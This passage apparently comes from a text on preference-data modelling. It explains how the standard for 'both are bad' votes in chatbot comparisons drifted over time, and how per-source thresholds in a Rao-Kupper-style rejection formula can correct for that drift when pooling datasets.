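Suppose a user asks for a brutal roast and gets two polite refusals. An Arena voter might call both bad, while a Llama 2 safety annotator would call both safe. If these labels are treated as measuring the same thing, the zero point becomes meaningless. Safety and general quality need separate scores, or at least separate thresholds.

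The standard for calling both responses bad can also change within one source. In 14 chatbot pairs that Chen and colleagues could compare between 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, although the chatbots hadn't changed. In the grounded Rao-Kupper model, two equally good chatbots would each need a score of 1.00 to produce the earlier share and 0.50 to produce the later one. A reward model trained on votes from both periods would therefore get conflicting evidence about what is acceptable.

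Harder prompts could explain some of the increase, but it remained at about 1.6 points a month after the researchers controlled for prompt language, subject and difficulty. The increase also appeared when they compared votes from the same network address over time. The stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so preferences between answers seem to have been much more stable than judgements of whether either was good enough.

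Both-bad pairs may not disappear as models improve. The average chatbot on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to win 78% of comparisons with the average one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

Chen and colleagues show that unchanged chatbots can serve as a reference. For each chatbot, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from that chatbot's results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

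A developer could do something similar when pooling datasets by giving each source and period its own threshold, c. In the rejection formula, e^c would replace the 1:

P(both bad) = e^c / (e^c + e^a + e^b).

One threshold has to stay at 0 to fix the scale. As with preference grades, estimating the others requires some pairs that judges from more than one source have labelled.
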